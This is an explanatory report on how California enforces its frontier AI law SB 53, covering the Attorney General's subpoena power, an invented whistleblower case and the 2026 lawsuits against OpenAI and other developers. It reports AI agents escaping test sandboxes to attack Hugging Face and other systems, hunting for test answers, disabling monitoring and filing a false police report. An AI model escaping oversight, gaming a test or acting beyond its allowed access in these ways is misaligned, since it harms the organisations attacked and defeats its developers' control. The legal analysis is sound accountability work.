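The California Supreme Court's *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961) shows how far the Attorney General's subpoena power goes. While investigating whether concrete block makers had broken competition laws, Attorney General Stanley Mosk subpoenaed documents from Rocklite, a manufacturer. When the company ignored the subpoena and two court orders, a trial court fined it $500 and ordered four of its officers jailed until it produced the documents.

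The Supreme Court cancelled the punishment because Mosk's office had improperly served the subpoena on a sales manager. But the court upheld the power itself. The Attorney General can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", without a pending lawsuit or formal hearing. The court also rejected Rocklite's argument that the competition laws' own rules on gathering evidence displaced the general power. The same argument would be even weaker under SB 53, which has no such rules.

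The court also required that the Attorney General have authority to make the inquiry, that his demand not be too vague, and that the information be reasonably relevant. A corporation cannot refuse to produce its records by claiming the privilege against self-incrimination.

If a company refuses to comply with a subpoena, the Attorney General has to ask a superior court to enforce it. The company must state its objections, and only the judge in that proceeding can rule on them, according to Public.Law's *Government Code section 11187*. The company risks contempt, the offence of disobeying a court, only if it defies the judge's order. A company can therefore delay an investigation by objecting, even if it loses.

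### From a concern to a penalty: an invented case

Suppose Dana tests models for biological risks at Halden AI, an invented company with $3 billion in annual revenue. Halden promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new frontier model before release. It then releases a model before the laboratory has finished testing it, but states in its transparency report that it followed the framework.

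Dana first uses the internal channel. Halden must update her monthly, but SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing the investigation. The case could stall here if she accepts a reassuring answer, or if she gives up because her managers could guess who complained, since so few people knew about the unfinished test. It also matters who runs the channel. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's legal team ran its channel in 2025 and would also have to defend the company.

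After three months Dana calls the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which SB 53 opens to covered employees. The Labor Code requires the office to keep callers' identities confidential during its initial review, although the Institute criticises this route for having no confidentiality requirement. Dana might still worry about confidentiality after that review. If she had worked for the outside laboratory, a non-disclosure agreement might have kept her from calling.

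The call could lead to no action if nobody at the Attorney General's office understands why the missing test matters. Cal OES can't help, because nobody has been hurt and Halden has no incident to report. If the office does take up the case, it can subpoena the laboratory's contract, the test results and emails about the release date. Halden might call the demand too broad and force a court hearing.

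If the emails show that managers knew the test was unfinished, the Attorney General could allege two violations, one for breaking the framework and one for the misleading statement. Halden might answer that it had promised only to begin the test before release. If the court counted each violation once, the penalty would be at most $2 million, and the Attorney General might decide the case was not worth a trial.

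### What the state has set up so far

When the law took effect, Cal OES had no official reporting system and offered only contact details, according to Today's General Counsel's *How GCs Can Get Ahead of California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. It now has a secure online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The agency's cybersecurity centre runs the portal, which accepts incident reports from developers and the public, as well as the internal-use summaries.

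Ganz and Koch report that the Attorney General's office announced it was hiring an AI expert. They also cite a survey of frontier lab employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. The survey is weak evidence about the whole workforce because Koch founded the group that ran it and their article does not give the number of respondents.

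Neither Cal OES nor the Attorney General appears to have published any figures yet. From 1 January 2027, each must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about the material it has reviewed. The Cal OES report will cover critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General's will cover disclosures from covered employees. The Attorney General's report need not include tips from other employees under the general whistleblower law, so it could leave out some of the evidence most useful for a penalty case.

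Anonymity will be difficult with so few companies. In January 2026 the Institute could identify only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as a large one. There are probably more by now, but even a short description of an incident could reveal which company was involved. The first reports may therefore contain little more than totals. A low total could mean that little went wrong, that few events met the Act's definitions, or that employees were afraid to speak.

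## What Bonta has said and done, and why his suit against OpenAI cites other laws

Bonta began preparing to enforce California's new AI laws before most of them took effect. In autumn 2025 he announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). Cease, Weaver and colleagues expected the new staff to help him enforce those laws, including SB 53.

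By February 2026 the plan had become what Bonta called an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" in an interview for Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). CalMatters' *SB 69* (2025) describes a bill that would have made the Attorney General set up a dedicated AI team with legal and technical staff. A committee held the bill back in August 2025, but Bonta went ahead without the mandate. He does not appear to have said how many people work in the programme, so it is hard to tell whether it has the eight staff his department once estimated it would need for SB 53.

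Most of Bonta's early action on AI involved ordinary consumer protection. In 2025 he issued two legal advisories reminding businesses that existing state laws apply to AI. In January 2026 he opened an investigation into sexual images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, and within days he ordered the company to stop, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). xAI said it had added measures to block such requests. Bonta told Reuters that stopping "doesn't mean you get a pass on what you did."

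Bonta seems to have said much less about SB 53 itself. When a watchdog alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, his office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. His first known major investigation of a frontier developer's safety practices began after the Hugging Face attack.

### The investigation of OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and said they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over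 alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

In 2025 Bonta was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring into a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. In return, OpenAI signed a binding agreement with him that included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. If the committee never reviewed the experimental models, or reviewed them and missed the danger, Bonta could ask whether OpenAI had kept the agreement, separately from whether it had complied with SB 53.

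Bonta announced a formal investigation in September 2026, saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". On 30 September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an inquiry into "incidents" involving OpenAI's models, so by then the investigation covered more than Hugging Face. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports Bonta's statement that companies have a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks, during testing as well as after release.

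On the same day, he told a business conference that his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. He called the work "a top priority" and "all hands on deck", according to TheWrap's *Rob Bonta: We're Looking Very Closely at OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

OpenAI also announced that day that it had notified 100 outside organisations of incidents. Some of its models had bypassed an organisation's security controls, and others might have made an online service less available or otherwise harmed a website.

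Duball also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent safety evaluators. One had been the company's contact for outside groups reviewing the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information". SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who disclosed information only to outside evaluators, because evaluators are not among the recipients it lists. The law would protect an employee who took the same concerns to Bonta, if its other conditions were met.

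### The complaint of 16 November

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, 47 days after serving the subpoena. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in an environment they could break out of and did not watch them properly. He also alleges that OpenAI adds safeguards to the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out or removes them during experiments.

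Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

Bonta presents the attack, which involved roughly 700 agents, as one of many incidents. OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta alleges that in other incidents, agents attacked or gained unauthorised access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information. Agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

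The count of 80 shows that escapes were not rare, but it doesn't measure how serious they were, and the best-known cases may be much worse than the rest. Bonta says he cannot assess them all because OpenAI refused to give him detailed information. He describes its response to his subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the same accusation of obstruction.

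Two other allegations are closer to the subject of SB 53. Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. He also accuses it of misleading customers and the public by claiming that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes (environments isolated from the outside world).

He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the public nuisance. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the UCL, restitution of improperly obtained money or property, and any profits from the violations.

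OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He added that it would continue to work "constructively" with Bonta's office. In August OpenAI had already promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning, according to Lecher (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*.

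Being singled out is a weak legal defence, since one company's violation does not excuse another's. The comparison with other companies could still help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry and therefore not unfair. The new safeguards could reduce the need for a court order, but they do not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people before July.

On 22 November Bonta defended the suit in his weekly newsletter, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). As of early December, it appears that OpenAI had not formally answered the suit and the court had not ruled.

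### Does the suit rely on SB 53?

The complaint's caption cites the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets authorised public officials act to end a public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the introduction names SB 53, and Xinhua's account of the claims mentions only the UCL and public nuisance. Bonta could still be using SB 53 indirectly, because the UCL bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a plaintiff can treat a violation of almost any other law as an "unlawful" practice. It is therefore unclear whether he accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

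The facts he alleges would support some SB 53 claims better than others. A claim that OpenAI illegally failed to report the Hugging Face attack looks weak, since Cal OES considered the attack below the reporting threshold. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the known damage is far below $1 billion.

A later episode might fit SB 53 better. According to Boone, Bonta notes in the complaint that OpenAI reported in early October that its internally deployed agents were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A developer must report deception by its own model even if nobody is hurt, and the exception for tests might not apply to agents that OpenAI was using in its own work. But Bonta would have to show that the agents used deception rather than simply switching something off, and that the episode revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI may also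 have reported the episode to Cal OES, which keeps incident reports confidential.

The claim that OpenAI broke its own policies is probably the most promising basis for an SB 53 penalty, because Bonta would not have to prove harm. However, SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its published frontier AI framework, not for breaking other internal policies. If OpenAI promised in its framework to test dangerous models only in secure sandboxes and then tested them elsewhere, it may have broken the Act. Bonta does not identify a specific promise like this in the introduction to the complaint.

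His claim about misleading statements could also fall under SB 53, but only if the statements were about catastrophic risk, how OpenAI managed it, or whether OpenAI was following its framework. A general assurance that sandboxes are secure might not qualify, and OpenAI could rely on SB 53's good-faith exception. Under the UCL, Bonta can challenge misleading claims about any part of the business if they are likely to deceive the public.

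### What each law would let a court do

The two laws offer very different remedies:

| | SB 53 | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation for each defendant |
| Orders to change conduct | Not mentioned in the penalty section | Available |
| Restitution | Not mentioned in the penalty section | Available |
| Who can seek penalties | Only the Attorney General | The Attorney General and some local prosecutors |

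One defendant would have to commit 400 UCL violations to owe as much as one maximum SB 53 penalty. Bonta has sued two OpenAI entities, so 200 violations would be enough if both were liable for each one.

The penalty depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. If it treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the maximum under the UCL would be $200,000 for each defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. If all 80 also violated SB 53, the maximum under that law would be $80 million, but probably few of them did.

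The UCL penalty could be much larger if each misleading statement, or each person who received one, counted as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson in a case the Attorney General brought under the UCL and the state's false advertising law. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 for each deceptive communication about the company's pelvic mesh implants. OpenAI has far more customers than a maker of surgical implants, but Bonta would have to connect the alleged deception to them.

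Court orders may matter more than money here. Under the UCL, a judge could require OpenAI to isolate its tests properly or monitor them at all times, and could punish the company for contempt if it disobeyed.

The nuisance claim would also lead to a court order, but it may be harder to win. Bonta has to show interference with a right shared by a community or a substantial number of people, and OpenAI could answer that its agents attacked particular organisations and did little lasting damage. He responds that almost any system connected to the internet could be attacked next. The California Attorney General's office argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The case may therefore depend on whether the court accepts a risk of future attacks as a present nuisance.

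### Why Bonta may have chosen the older laws

Bonta does not appear to have said why the caption leaves out SB 53, so any account of his reasons is an inference. The UCL allows court orders, which explains why he would want to use it but not why he would omit SB 53. He could have made claims under both laws in the same suit and asked for the larger penalties as well.

Bonta most likely did not cite SB 53 because he lacks evidence. To prove that OpenAI broke its framework, he would need records showing that the company's actions violated a specific promise, and he says OpenAI has withheld much of what he asked for. The lawsuit gives him another way to get those records, since each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses. If they show a violation of SB 53, he could ask the court to let him add a claim.

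He may also not have wanted this suit to be the first test of SB 53. A judge could read the Act narrowly, or OpenAI could challenge it under the First Amendment, and a loss would weaken the law against every other developer. Courts have decades of experience with the UCL, and a federal law aimed at AI safety rules might not preempt the UCL even if it preempted SB 53. But if Bonta avoids SB 53 whenever a case is difficult, companies will have less reason to fear its penalties.

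### The Public Citizen suit against five developers

The advocacy groups Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI brought their own UCL case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court in November 2026. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* describes a document Anthropic filed on 10 November as coming "just this week", so they probably sued a few days before Bonta did.

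Their case is much broader than his. They begin with the Hugging Face attack, but also cite incidents in which one AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and another bypassed a paywall around Georgia's vote count data. News reports they cite attribute both incidents to Anthropic's models. They argue that the five companies do not fully understand their systems, have no reliable way to control them and have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. As evidence that the companies know this, they quote warnings from the companies' leaders, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

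Such warnings could help show that a company knew about a danger. They are weaker evidence that it broke the law, since an executive can believe AI is dangerous in general and still run a company that takes lawful precautions. The groups also have to connect each defendant to a practice that a judge could order it to stop. That may be easier for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents appear in the groups' examples, than for a company quoted mainly on future risks.

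The groups ask only for an injunction. Their caption cites only the UCL, while Bonta also sues under the public nuisance law. Their opening allegations do not name SB 53.

Private plaintiffs may be able to use SB 53 through the UCL's "unlawful" branch, though no court appears to have decided the question. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, but an injunction under the UCL is a different remedy. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers bring a UCL claim based on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under that law directly. The court reasoned that another law blocks a UCL claim only if it bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. SB 53 does neither expressly, and it preserves remedies under other laws.

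The companies could reply that legislators gave enforcement to a single official so that developers would not face conflicting lawsuits over the same safety plan. They could also cite Wiener's assurance that SB 53 created no new liability for harms caused by AI systems. The plaintiffs seem to have the better argument on the Act's wording, but a judge might hesitate to let anyone with a UCL claim enforce a law this technical.

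Standing, the right to bring a case, could be a bigger obstacle. Since Proposition 64 passed in 2004, private plaintiffs can sue under the UCL only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time or other resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. Money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count. Each of the four groups would therefore need to show that the companies' conduct forced it to divert resources from other work, which may be difficult for a group that already existed to campaign about AI.

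Even if the groups overcame these obstacles, they would have to prove a violation of SB 53 without Bonta's power to issue subpoenas before suing, and they could not collect civil penalties under either law.
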